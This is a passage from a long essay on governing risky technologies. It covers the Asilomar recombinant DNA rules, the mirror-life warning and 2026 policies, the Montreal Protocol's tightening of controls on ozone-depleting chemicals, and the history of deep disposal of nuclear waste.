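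The weakened strain was a technical fix. Walls and safety rules protect people only if workers use them properly, whereas a bacterium that cannot live outside the laboratory makes a spill harmless even if the worker was careless. The strain also spared universities the cost of the most elaborate buildings.

During their free time at Asilomar, biologists had held workshops to design such strains, and some expected to have one within weeks. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama in Birmingham, needed more than a year to make one. Bacteria often have more than one way of meeting a need, and some early mutants that should have died survived by making a protective coating. A single defect was also unreliable because a chance mutation could reverse it, so Curtiss had to combine several. Each new defect made the strain harder to grow. NIH approved it for EK2 work in December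 1976, and researchers soon complained that it died easily even in the laboratory.

Curtiss showed that a safe strain was possible, but it arrived later and was less convenient to use than people at Asilomar had hoped. Much of its political effect had come earlier, when the prospect of such a strain helped the conference agree to resume research before anyone knew how large the danger was.

### Relaxing the rules

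By 1977 biologists had better evidence, most of it about the E. coli strain K-12. About fifty specialists met that June in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that adding foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into a bacterium that causes epidemics. The strain had lived in laboratories since 1922 and had lost much of what a bacterium needs to live in the gut. Volunteers who swallowed it cleared it within days. Some participants objected that the summary of the meeting left out other questions, such as whether K-12 could transfer its new genes to hardier bacteria.

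Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH then carried out a version of the experiment that had caused the original alarm. Working at the highest level of containment, they put DNA from a virus that infects mice in tiny doses into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria did not infect the mice. Some forms of the recombinant DNA did cause infection when the researchers injected it directly, and critics said NIH had interpreted the results too favourably. Still, the experiment was a fair test of the fear that Pollack had raised, and the results gave that fear little support.

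NIH issued relaxed guidelines in December 1978. It loosened them again in 1980, when it allowed most experiments in E. coli K-12 to proceed at the lowest level of physical containment, and several more times later. The NIH director made these decisions, so the agency was regulating research it also funded. The director's advisory committee at first consisted almost entirely of scientists. Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for NIH, held a public hearing on the 1978 revision and enlarged the committee so that about a third of its members came from outside science. Britain had included trade unionists and representatives of the public on its equivalent committee from the start. In 1977 and 1978, Congress considered several bills that would have given the rules legal force and extended them to companies. Scientists lobbied against the strictest ones, and none of the bills passed.

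The evidence justified relaxing the rules for K-12, but was much less informative about other hosts. NIH kept stricter rules for dangerous pathogens, which suggests that its officials recognised this.

### Was Asilomar a success?

Scientists often cite Asilomar as proof that they can govern a dangerous technology themselves. Researchers have since made recombinant organisms in many thousands of laboratories, with no known epidemic or cancer from the kind of experiment that Berg postponed. Containment probably explains little of this record, because NIH dropped most containment requirements for routine work within about five years and no harm followed. The particular danger that biologists feared in 1974 was almost certainly much smaller than they thought.

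The 1974 signatories were right that genetic engineering could make a germ more dangerous, although they chose an unlikely example. In 2001, Australian researchers who were trying to make mice infertile reported that they had accidentally produced a mouse virus that killed even many vaccinated animals. The precautions caused researchers some delay and expense, but the field recovered quickly, and American patients could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria in 1982.

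In 2015 MIRI, a research institute concerned with risks from AI, published *The Asilomar Conference: A Case Study in Risk Mitigation* by Katja Grace, who also wrote the Szilard study. Grace concluded that the dangers that prompted the conference were relatively immediate. Berg and other biologists were planning the experiments or could have begun them within months. The case therefore shows that scientists can respond to a near-term danger, but it is weaker evidence about planning decades in advance.

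Critics argue that the scientists kept control by limiting the discussion to laboratory safety. According to the organisers' own report, "ethical and legal concerns" was one of the five subjects on the programme, which partly contradicts the common claim that they ignored ethics. But that subject got only one evening, and the lawyers spent much of it on liability. The conference did not cover biological weapons or the genetic alteration of human beings. The organisers also proposed that the National Academy keep the tapes of the meeting but forbid anyone to copy or distribute them.

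Stanford had applied for a patent on the Cohen-Boyer method in November 1974, during the moratorium. Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first large company to use the method, two months before NIH issued its guidelines. The guidelines bound only institutions that took federal money, and companies followed them voluntarily. Soviet biologists attended the conference while their government was building a secret weapons programme that would use genetic engineering.

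Berg later defended the narrow agenda. The organisers had four days and an urgent decision to make, and he thought they could agree on safety but had little chance of agreeing on every other use of genetic engineering. Other institutions did take up some of the wider questions. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT in 1976 and appointed a review board of ordinary residents, who allowed the work to resume with extra safeguards. Rules for human gene therapy followed in the 1980s, well before doctors were ready to attempt much of it. Berg's defence is therefore quite persuasive on human genetics but weaker on commerce and weapons, where important decisions were being made during the same months.

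The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* calls the 1975 meeting a "watershed moment" but says its broader implications remain controversial. About 300 people returned to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary in February 2025, including biologists and many social scientists and policy specialists. Their programme covered biological weapons and uses of biotechnology outside the laboratory, which the original organisers had left out or prohibited. They also discussed mirror organisms, which nobody had yet made.

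### The warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life almost always uses left-handed amino acids, which make up proteins, and right-handed sugars, which form part of DNA. A mirror organism would use the opposite form of each. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse every part at once. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that scientists first warned in 1992 against making mirror life, and that the European Union, the United States and China nevertheless funded projects on it, some as recently as 2019.

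In December 2024, 38 scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria. They included two Nobel laureates and several people who had regarded a mirror bacterium as a long-term goal of their own research, and most had at first doubted that the risks were serious. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argues that immune systems depend on the shapes of molecules and might largely fail to recognise mirror bacteria, as might the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. A mirror bacterium could then infect many kinds of animals and plants and spread like an invasive species. The group could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species, including humans.

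They judged that the ability to make mirror life was at least a decade away. Two of them, writing in Think Global Health, gave a range of 10 to 30 years. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate in the group, thought it was "probably quite some ways off", according to *The story of mirror life* (2025), which puts the estimates at 10 to 50 years. The estimates depend on how many of the remaining steps prove difficult, which is hard to know before someone tries them.

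Adamala and colleagues considered applying the Asilomar fix to mirror bacteria by making them depend on a substance that exists only in laboratories. Evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard, and additional ones would lower the chance of escape without eliminating it. The weakened strain of 1976 protected people against accidents, but no such strain can protect them against deliberate misuse, a problem that had received less attention in 1975. Once someone had made a safely disabled mirror bacterium, others could remove its safeguards fairly easily or repeat the work without them.

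"Confronting risks of mirror life" recommended that governments and funders not permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria. It also called for preventing anyone from making certain components needed late in the process, such as a complete mirror genome, and suggested monitoring purchases of some materials. It proposed no new restrictions on individual mirror molecules or on most research into building ordinary cells from scratch.

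### Objections and decisions

One objection is that the danger is extrapolated from what scientists know about molecules and ordinary bacteria. Nobody has observed a mirror organism, and it would start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer nutrients. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British government science advisers pointed out that reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade immunity but also interfere with some of the ways it infects cells. This is a good reason to doubt the more confident descriptions of global disaster, but it weakens the recommendation less, because the recommendation requires only that disaster be plausible and the benefits small.

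Scientists also disagree about where to stop. Mirror molecules are useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Over 20 approved drugs contain at least one right-handed amino acid, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a commentary by hosts of a September 2026 conference on mirror life in Singapore. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) records that some scientists would stop before making a mirror ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins in a cell. Stopping there would leave more time to halt a dangerous project, but would give up a tool that could produce useful molecules. The UK Government's *Mirror life* summarises a January 2025 roundtable where British advisers discussed the need to distinguish single components clearly from anything that can reproduce itself, so that regulation does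 not stifle useful work.

The months after the warning resembled the start of the 1974 moratorium. At the 2025 Asilomar meeting, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risks. An article in Think Global Health said that all work towards mirror bacteria had stopped, as far as its writers knew, but that self-restraint was not enough. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has asked for a global moratorium.

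*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, goes further than a recommendation by barring federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which covers work that makes a biological agent more harmful in ways that could seriously damage society. A footnote adds creating mirror organisms to this definition. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years, and an independent board must review proposals that might fall under the ban. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives the release date as 28 July, so agencies have had little time to show how they will apply the policy.

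Like the 1976 guidelines, the policy works mainly through federal funding. Officials acknowledge that they would need further legislation to stop privately funded work. The policy also does not restrict most purely computational research, even when researchers use it to design new biological agents, and it does not specify which mirror components come too close to an organism. The White House science office must review the policy at least every four years. No binding ban exists worldwide.

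The question of who decides has also returned. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's Mirror Life Policy Working Group is preparing recommendations for governments and international bodies. Two of its four co-chairs, Wilmot James and Chenli Liu, signed the 2024 warning, and a fund set up to promote discussion of the danger provides its secretariat. They know the subject well, but the group is poorly placed to test whether prevention is necessary because it starts from the aim of preventing mirror life.

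### When the experiment is the danger

The scientists at Asilomar expected to learn by going ahead carefully. They began with strict containment, studied what their bacteria did, and relaxed the rules when the results were reassuring. Rowe and Martin could test the feared combination because a single infected mouse in a sealed laboratory would have been useful and manageable.

With mirror life, only part of this is possible. Researchers can safely study how immune systems respond to mirror proteins, since a protein cannot reproduce, and Adamala and colleagues encourage such work. If immune systems coped well, the case for a ban would be weaker. But researchers would have to make a whole mirror bacterium to find out how it would fare in soil, oceans and other organisms, as the hosts of the Singapore conference accept. Even if nothing escaped during the test, other people could then use the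 method to make their own. McCarty and Moorhouse, in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, conclude that although the risks are uncertain, it is "best not to find out".

The mirror-life proposal reverses the burden of proof that prevailed in 1975. The Asilomar rules let most experiments proceed with precautions while evidence accumulated. The new proposal forbids the decisive experiment until there is evidence of safety, though some of that evidence may be impossible to get without the experiment. Requiring such evidence would have been a serious mistake for recombinant DNA, whose benefits soon proved large. The requirement is easier to defend for mirror life because chemists can make mirror molecules without living mirror cells, and WHO sees few other benefits. The argument for a ban therefore depends on the lack of benefits as well as the size of the danger, and it would need to be reconsidered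 if someone found an important use that only a living mirror organism could serve.

A ban would also have to last much longer than the moratorium of 1974, which ended after seven months. As researchers improve the synthesis of mirror molecules and learn to build ordinary cells, the work will become cheaper and more people will be able to attempt it. The Singapore hosts also cite the argument of Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, that a sufficiently powerful AI system could considerably shorten the time needed to create a mirror bacterium. The hosts would rather increase scrutiny at each stage of the research than rely on one fixed limit, and they expect the limits to change with the science.

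## The ozone layer and a treaty built to be tightened

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were in use for more than forty years before anyone published a good reason to fear them. Chemists working for General Motors developed them in 1928 to replace refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if the refrigerator leaked. CFCs do not burn, have very low toxicity and react with almost nothing. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans and insulating foam, and as solvents for cleaning circuit boards. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured CFC-11 over the Atlantic and calculated that nearly all the CFC-11 ever released was still in the air. He and his colleagues saw "no conceivable hazard" in this.

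### The 1974 prediction

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, wondered where the gas would eventually go. Rain does not wash CFCs out of the air, and nothing near the ground breaks them down, so over the years they drift up into the stratosphere, which begins about 10 to 15 kilometres above the ground. Ozone there, a molecule made of three oxygen atoms, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In June 1974 Molina and Rowland argued in *Nature* that the same ultraviolet light would split CFC molecules and free their chlorine, which would then destroy ozone in two steps:

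Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can start again. One atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a less reactive compound. Since CFCs last for decades, the damage would continue long after people stopped releasing them. People who waited to measure a serious loss before acting would have to live with that loss for most of a lifetime.

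Manufacturers replied that the argument rested on laboratory chemistry and computer models, and that nobody had observed any loss of ozone. DuPont, the largest producer, told Congress in 1974 that it would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed them to be a health hazard. Some of these objections were self-serving, but the uncertainty was real. Ozone levels vary naturally with the seasons and the solar cycle, which made a change of a few per cent hard to detect. The US National Academy of Sciences kept revising its estimate of the eventual loss if emissions stayed constant. The estimate was about 7 per cent in 1976, 16 per cent in 1979, 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and only 2 to 4 per cent in 1984, as chemists remeasured some reactions and discovered others. An official who followed these reports could reasonably have decided that the problem was going away.

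The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. This was fairly easy because cheap hydrocarbons worked just as well as propellants. Other uses of CFCs kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world CFC production was back near its earlier peak.

### What the theory missed

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen to about two-thirds of its former level. A NASA satellite had recorded the low values too, but software had flagged them as probable errors, and NASA's scientists were still checking them when the British paper appeared.

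Nobody had predicted the Antarctic ozone hole. Models had projected a small loss spread around the world over many decades, with the greatest effect about 40 kilometres up. The hole was far deeper, came back every spring and lay mostly below 25 kilometres. The models had left out reactions on the surface of cloud particles. In winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps air over Antarctica, and the air becomes cold enough for thin clouds to form in the stratosphere. Chlorine compounds that normally do not react with ozone react on these clouds and turn into forms that break up easily when the sun returns. Chemicals containing bromine add to the damage, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the ozone treaties.

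Molina and Rowland had therefore identified the right chemicals and the right reason to act early. But they, like everyone else, had misjudged where the worst ozone loss would occur, how quickly it would come and how large it would be. A plan based on the published forecasts would have prepared for a much milder problem.

Diplomats signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while scientists were still arguing about whether chlorine or a change in the winds had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. That month, research aircraft flying from southern Chile found that ozone fell sharply wherever chlorine monoxide (ClO) rose. The scientists announced their first results two weeks after the signing. The first convincing evidence that ozone had also declined over the populated northern latitudes, by roughly 2 or 3 per cent since 1969, came in March 1988.

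Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, later maintained that the hole had not influenced the negotiations. It is hard to believe that it had no effect on a public that had seen the satellite pictures. But the delegates did base their figures on the gradual global loss that models predicted, and many of them thought of the treaty as insurance. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had estimated that without controls, Americans alive at the time or born by 2075 would develop more than 150 million additional skin cancers. The forecast was alarming, but the harm would be slow, and governments did not have to solve the problem on the first try, because sunlight constantly makes new ozone and the layer recovers once the chlorine declines.

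The danger was worse than the official forecasts. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3 per cent a year. In the simulation, about two-thirds of the world's ozone had disappeared by 2065. The planners of 1987 did not know this, but they did not have to, because they had written a treaty that they could strengthen.

### How the treaty works

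The first cuts were modest. Richer countries promised to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level from 1989 and to halve it by 1998. The EPA estimated that just stopping concentrations of the main CFCs from rising would have taken a cut of about 85 per cent. The protocol weighted each gas by the damage it does to ozone, so members could shift their cuts among the five. Countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could wait ten years.

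Members must review the controls at least every four years in light of assessments by expert panels. One panel covers the science and another covers the available technology and its costs. The panels work to a fixed timetable. NOAA, the US atmospheric agency, published a timetable for the science panel's 2026 report that included second drafts in January, outside review in April, a week-long meeting in Geneva in July and a summary for governments in September. A government can therefore reopen the question without creating a crisis or waiting for one.

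The technology panel has probably been as important as the science. Its members included engineers from companies that used CFCs, who knew which uses were easy to give up. In 1989, when the treaty still required a cut of only half, the panel concluded that industry could eliminate more than 95 per cent of CFC use by 2000. The policy scholar Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, gives the panel's work much of the credit for the rapid cuts that followed.

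Members can speed up cuts to a listed chemical through a procedure called an adjustment. If they can't reach consensus, they may adopt it by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the richer and the poorer members, but they have always agreed without a vote. An adjustment binds every member about six months after formal notice, without ratification by any parliament. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

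CFC-11 shows how quickly adjustments changed the treaty for richer countries.

| Meeting | Required cuts from the 1986 level |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 20% from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998, with no end date |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997 and 100% from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% from 1994 and 100% from 1996 |

In a little over five years, a promise to halve the use of CFC-11 became a duty to end nearly all of it, with a deadline two and a half years earlier than the original deadline for halving. Poorer countries had until 2010. The London and Copenhagen meetings also amended the treaty to cover other chemicals, including carbon tetrachloride and the fumigant methyl bromide.

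Negotiators also had to deal with countries that might stay out of the treaty and take over the CFC business. Members could not import CFCs from non-members from 1990, or export to them from 1993. A country that made refrigerators for export had good reason to join. China and India held back at first because they expected to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. In London, members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays poorer countries the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The threat of losing trade might have made them join without the money, but it would have been a poor way to get them to close their CFC factories.

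### Did the substitutes come first?

Governments could agree to restrict CFCs in spray cans because DuPont already had replacements, but this common explanation is mostly wrong for other uses. DuPont had looked for substitutes in the late 1970s and identified several promising chemicals, including the refrigerant later sold as HFC-134a. It largely stopped around 1980, when the forecasts were becoming milder and new American regulation looked unlikely. The chemicals would have cost several times as much as CFCs, and nobody would have bought them while CFCs were legal.

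In 1986, during the negotiations, DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs and estimated that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market. European producers suspected that it had a secret lead in developing them. But the company was not eager to give up CFCs. On 4 March 1988, its chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making them. Twenty days later, after scientists had reported ozone loss over northern latitudes, DuPont announced that it would stop.

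The economist Eugénie Dugoua later compared research on CFC substitutes with research on other industrial pollutants and found that patents and scientific papers on the substitutes rose sharply after the treaty. Some of the best replacements came from outside the chemical industry. The telephone company AT&T helped develop a solvent from citrus peel for cleaning circuit boards, and other electronics firms developed a soldering method that made cleaning unnecessary. A planner who asked CFC producers about replacements in 1985 would have missed both.

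So most of the substitutes came after the rules, although some knowledge of them already existed. That knowledge was enough to make the small first cuts acceptable, and the cuts gave companies a reason to find out the rest. This fits Sarewitz and Nelson's view that research is most productive where a technical core already exists. Chemists understood refrigerants well and needed toxicity tests and factories more than a discovery.

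### Substitutes that warm the climate

The first replacements were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which still contain chlorine but mostly break down before they reach the stratosphere. Members treated HCFCs as temporary from the start, began to control them in 1992, and brought the end date forward in 2007. The next group, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), contain no chlorine and do no significant harm to ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a warms the planet about 1,400 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide.

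This did not surprise specialists, who had calculated the warming effect of HFCs by 1989. The switch was still reasonable at the time, because CFC-12 has a warming effect several times greater than that of HFC-134a, which replaced it. IISD, an environmental research institute, has reported an estimate that the treaty's original measures will avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050. But demand for air conditioning would keep growing, and HFCs could still do a lot of harm in large enough amounts. By 2009 scientists were projecting that HFC emissions in 2050 could have 9 to 19 per cent of the warming effect of that year's carbon dioxide emissions.

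Micronesia and Mauritius proposed in 2009 that the ozone treaty should cover HFCs. Opponents objected that a treaty about ozone should not regulate gases that do not destroy it, and agreement took seven years. Under the Kigali Amendment of October 2016, richer countries must cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036, and poorer ones by 80 or 85 per cent in the mid-2040s. In *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), the International Ozone Commission reports that the amendment is expected to avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

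The early results are good. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) says that almost all members have met their first targets, and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. But because HFCs needed an amendment, countries could decline to take part, and the Secretariat was still urging 25 members to ratify in July 2026. Funding is also tighter. The technology panel estimated that poorer countries would need $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion for 2027 to 2029. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The previous three-year budget was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

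The newest refrigerants may again replace one problem with another. Some warm the climate very little but break down into trifluoroacetic acid, a persistent substance that many definitions class as one of the PFAS, or "forever chemicals". KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* reports that campaigners at the November meeting listed PFAS pollution among the threats to the treaty's achievements. Scientists disagree about how harmful the acid is at the levels now in the environment. In many uses, refrigerator makers can avoid it by using hydrocarbons, ammonia or carbon dioxide, though hydrocarbons can burn and ammonia is one of the poisonous gases that CFCs replaced.

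### The CFC-11 that should not have been there

By 2010 every member had promised to stop making CFC-11 for ordinary uses, and governments reported almost no production. Old foam and refrigerators would leak for decades, but total emissions should have kept falling. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that since 2012 the amount in the air had declined only about half as fast as in the decade before. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter, and concluded that someone was probably making the gas again.

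They reached this conclusion from ordinary air samples. CFC-11 mixes slowly between the hemispheres, and the difference in concentration between north and south had grown, which suggested a northern source. In Hawaii, air with more CFC-11 also contained more of other gases that industry in eastern Asia releases. The researchers could not locate the source more precisely, and they had to rule out a change in the winds as the main explanation.

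The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted foam makers in China and found 18 companies that admitted using CFC-11. The chemical was cheaper than the legal substitute, an HCFC that the same treaty was now restricting. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Chinese officials questioned the scale of the problem but carried out inspections and closed illegal plants. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level, soon enough to limit the delay in ozone recovery.

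The treaty's reporting system had missed all of this because it depends on governments to declare what their factories make. Independent measurement revealed the violation about six years after it began, partly because two good stations happened to be downwind. Nobody has firmly located the source of the rest of the increase, and large parts of South America, Africa and Asia have no station close enough to find such a source.

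Members know about this weakness. The Ozone Secretariat reports that at the November 2026 meeting, members discussed new stations but could not agree on matters such as how host countries would run them. They also considered HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories produce as a by-product. Atmospheric measurements show more of it than governments report. Members asked for more analysis and encouraged one another to share data voluntarily, which is a weak response to a discrepancy much like the one that exposed the CFC-11 emissions.

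### Recovery

Members have phased out 99.5 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls. However, chlorine leaves the stratosphere slowly. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) estimates that levels of these substances over Antarctica have fallen by roughly a third since about 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

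More recent estimates for the Antarctic are somewhat later. ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gives the 2070s. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research finding that space debris and emissions from feedstocks could delay recovery by up to a decade. Feedstocks are ozone-depleting chemicals that factories turn into other products, such as plastics. The treaty exempts them because its drafters assumed that very little would escape, but the 2022 assessment found that more escapes than they had assumed. Members postponed a decision on feedstocks in 2025, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). The next full assessment, due at the end of 2026, also covers proposals to put reflective particles into the stratosphere, which could affect ozone, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

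The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to recovery. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979, because the polar vortex was unusually strong. It peaked at 10.5 million square miles, and Newman told ABC News that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000. To separate the treaty's effect from the weather, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, compared the pattern of ozone change across heights and months with the pattern that models produce when chlorine falls. The match was close enough for them to attribute the recovery to the treaty with high confidence. Evidence that strong came more than thirty years after the treaty was signed, and if members had waited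 for it before making deeper cuts, there would have been no recovery.

### Can other treaties copy it?

Petteri Taalas, then head of WMO, said in 2023 that "ozone action sets a precedent for climate action" (Braun, 2023, *Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius*). Many scholars of treaties are more doubtful. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributed the difference between the Montreal Protocol and the Kyoto Protocol on climate mostly to what each would cost the United States. American officials had estimated that the ozone treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and yield more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. On those figures, the United States would have gained even by acting alone. The economist Scott Barrett adds that the treaty's trade measures made joining attractive for nearly every other country.

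The industry was also unusually easy to regulate. Five companies made all American CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. These firms could expect to sell the replacements, often at a higher price. Burning coal and oil, by contrast, is part of almost every economic activity, and an oil company has no similar product to sell instead. CFCs were also easier to monitor, because they have no natural source and stay in the air long enough for a few dozen stations to check the world total.

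In 1987 industry could not yet supply substitutes for most uses, which weakens the argument from substitutes. In other fields too, a modest rule with a credible threat of stricter ones might produce alternatives that nobody can name today. But the other differences are real, and the treaty's own record supports the doubters on one point. Nitrous oxide, which comes largely from fertilised soil, is now the most important ozone-depleting emission, and the protocol does not control it. In July 2026 Lesotho withdrew a proposal merely to request more information about the gas. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes a heated debate, and some delegates said the gas was outside the treaty's scope. Controlling it would mean changing how millions of farmers grow food, and there is no simple replacement for nitrogen fertiliser.

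## Burying nuclear waste for a million years

Fresh reactor fuel is so weakly radioactive that workers can handle it with gloves. After a few years in a reactor, it is far more dangerous. Even ten years after operators remove it, an unshielded bundle of this spent fuel would give anyone standing beside it a fatal dose within minutes. Most of the radiation at that age comes from fragments of split uranium atoms, such as caesium-137, which loses half its radioactivity every 30 years. After 300 years, or ten halvings, about a thousandth of the caesium remains. But spent fuel also contains plutonium-239, which takes 24,000 years to halve, and neptunium-237, which takes about two million.

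After several centuries, the fuel mainly endangers people who swallow or inhale it. Planners therefore worry most about groundwater, which could reach buried waste, dissolve a little and carry it to a well. Such a leak would be slow and would mostly harm people nearby. The planners' most pessimistic assumption was that society would sooner or later stop looking after the waste.

Spent fuel cools in pools of water until operators can move it into steel and concrete casks. The casks have worked well for decades, but someone has to guard them, inspect them and eventually replace them. Homeland Security Newswire's *America’s Nuclear Waste Impasse* distinguishes this storage from disposal, which aims to isolate the waste without relying on people to manage it indefinitely.

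### The Faustian bargain

In 1972 Weinberg wrote in *Science* that nuclear scientists had made a "Faustian bargain" with society. They offered an almost inexhaustible source of energy, and in return they asked for "both a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" that people were not used to (quoted in Nuclear Green, 2010, a blog on nuclear power). Weinberg compared the people who would have to watch over nuclear energy to the "military priesthood" that guards nuclear weapons. He thought the bargain worth accepting, and he restated it more than twenty years later in *社会制度と原子力(その2)* (Weinberg, 1996), the Japanese edition of a sequel.

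Nuclear Green argues that the molten-salt reactor, which Weinberg's own laboratory had developed, had already made the bargain potentially obsolete. Such reactors could consume much of the plutonium, but they would still produce other radioactive waste, and no country has built a fleet of them.

Deep burial was a way to escape most of the bargain. If rock could contain the waste, it would not matter whether later governments were competent or even existed. This made deep burial a technical fix in Weinberg's sense, and a decisive one if it worked.

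The Swedish nuclear industry developed the best-known design, KBS-3, and published the final version in 1983. Workers seal spent fuel in a canister with an iron core and a copper shell five centimetres thick, then lower it into a hole in crystalline rock more than 400 metres underground. They pack the hole with bentonite, a clay that swells when it absorbs groundwater. The copper resists corrosion, and the clay slows the movement of water and cushions the canister if the rock shifts. If a canister leaks, the clay and rock should hold back most of what escapes. In Mediafax's *O țară UE dă undă verde primului depozit geologic din lume* (2026), Jaakko Leino of STUK, Finland's nuclear regulator, says that safety does not depend on any single structure or material.

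That claim is only partly reassuring, since the barriers can share a weakness. The clay protects the copper canister, for example, so a fault in the clay could also shorten the canister's life. taz's *Endlagersuche in Skandinavien* reports that some corrosion experts fear the copper could leak after only 100 years. The Swedish regulator considered this objection and still found the design acceptable.

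### From Kansas to Nevada

American planners first favoured salt. The National Academy of Sciences recommended it in 1957, because a salt bed that has lasted for 200 million years has clearly not had much water flowing through it. Salt also creeps under pressure, which closes cracks. During the 1960s Weinberg's laboratory tested the idea with spent fuel in a disused mine at Lyons, Kansas, and in 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission chose Lyons for a repository.

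State geologists then pointed out that oil and gas companies had drilled many holes through the salt. A company mining salt nearby had also pumped water underground and could not say where it had gone. The commission gave up the site in 1972. The salt had stayed dry for millions of years, but people had damaged its seal within a few decades. The commission had not checked the site properly before announcing its choice.

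The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 was supposed to prevent another such mistake. It required the Department of Energy to compare several sites and plan for two repositories, and it committed the government to start collecting spent fuel in 1998. In 1986 the department chose three finalists for the first repository, in Nevada, Texas and Washington State, and suspended its search for a second, which most people expected to be in the east. The following year Congress ordered the department to study only the Nevada site, Yucca Mountain.

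Studying only Yucca Mountain saved the great expense of studying three sites at once, but left the department with no alternative if the site failed. Nevada had no nuclear power plants and little influence in Congress. Its politicians called the law the "Screw Nevada bill" and never accepted that the choice had been scientific.

Planners favoured the mountain because it was dry and the tunnels would lie about 300 metres above the water table. In the 1990s, researchers found traces in the rock suggesting that some rainwater had reached the depth of the repository in less than 50 years, though later measurements disagreed. The department came to rely more on metal, and planned to put the waste in nickel-alloy containers beneath titanium shields that would keep off dripping water. Although the design was meant to spare later generations work, it left them the large and costly job of installing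 the shields about a century later, just before the repository closed.

### How long is long enough?

In 2001 the EPA limited the dose from Yucca Mountain to 15 millirem a year for 10,000 years. An average American receives about 300 millirem a year from natural sources. The limit applied to an imaginary person who lives about 18 kilometres from the repository, drinks two litres of local well water a day and eats some local food.

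Most of the containers would probably still be intact after 10,000 years, and the highest doses would come hundreds of thousands of years later. In 1995 a National Academy committee found no scientific reason for limiting the safety standard to 10,000 years, and judged that scientists could assess most of the geology for about a million years. Because Congress had told the EPA to follow the Academy's advice, a federal appeals court struck down the agency's 10,000-year cut-off in July 2004, without deciding what period would be safe.

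The EPA's revised 2008 standard kept the limit of 15 millirem for the first 10,000 years and added a limit of 100 millirem for the rest of the million. Critics objected to giving distant descendants less protection. The EPA replied that calculations so far ahead were much more uncertain. That uncertainty is also a reason for a stricter limit, since the true dose could be higher than estimated.

The longer period changed what engineers had to consider. Experts put the chance of molten rock breaking into the repository at about 1.7 in 100 million each year, which adds up to about 0.017 per cent over 10,000 years and 1.7 per cent over a million.

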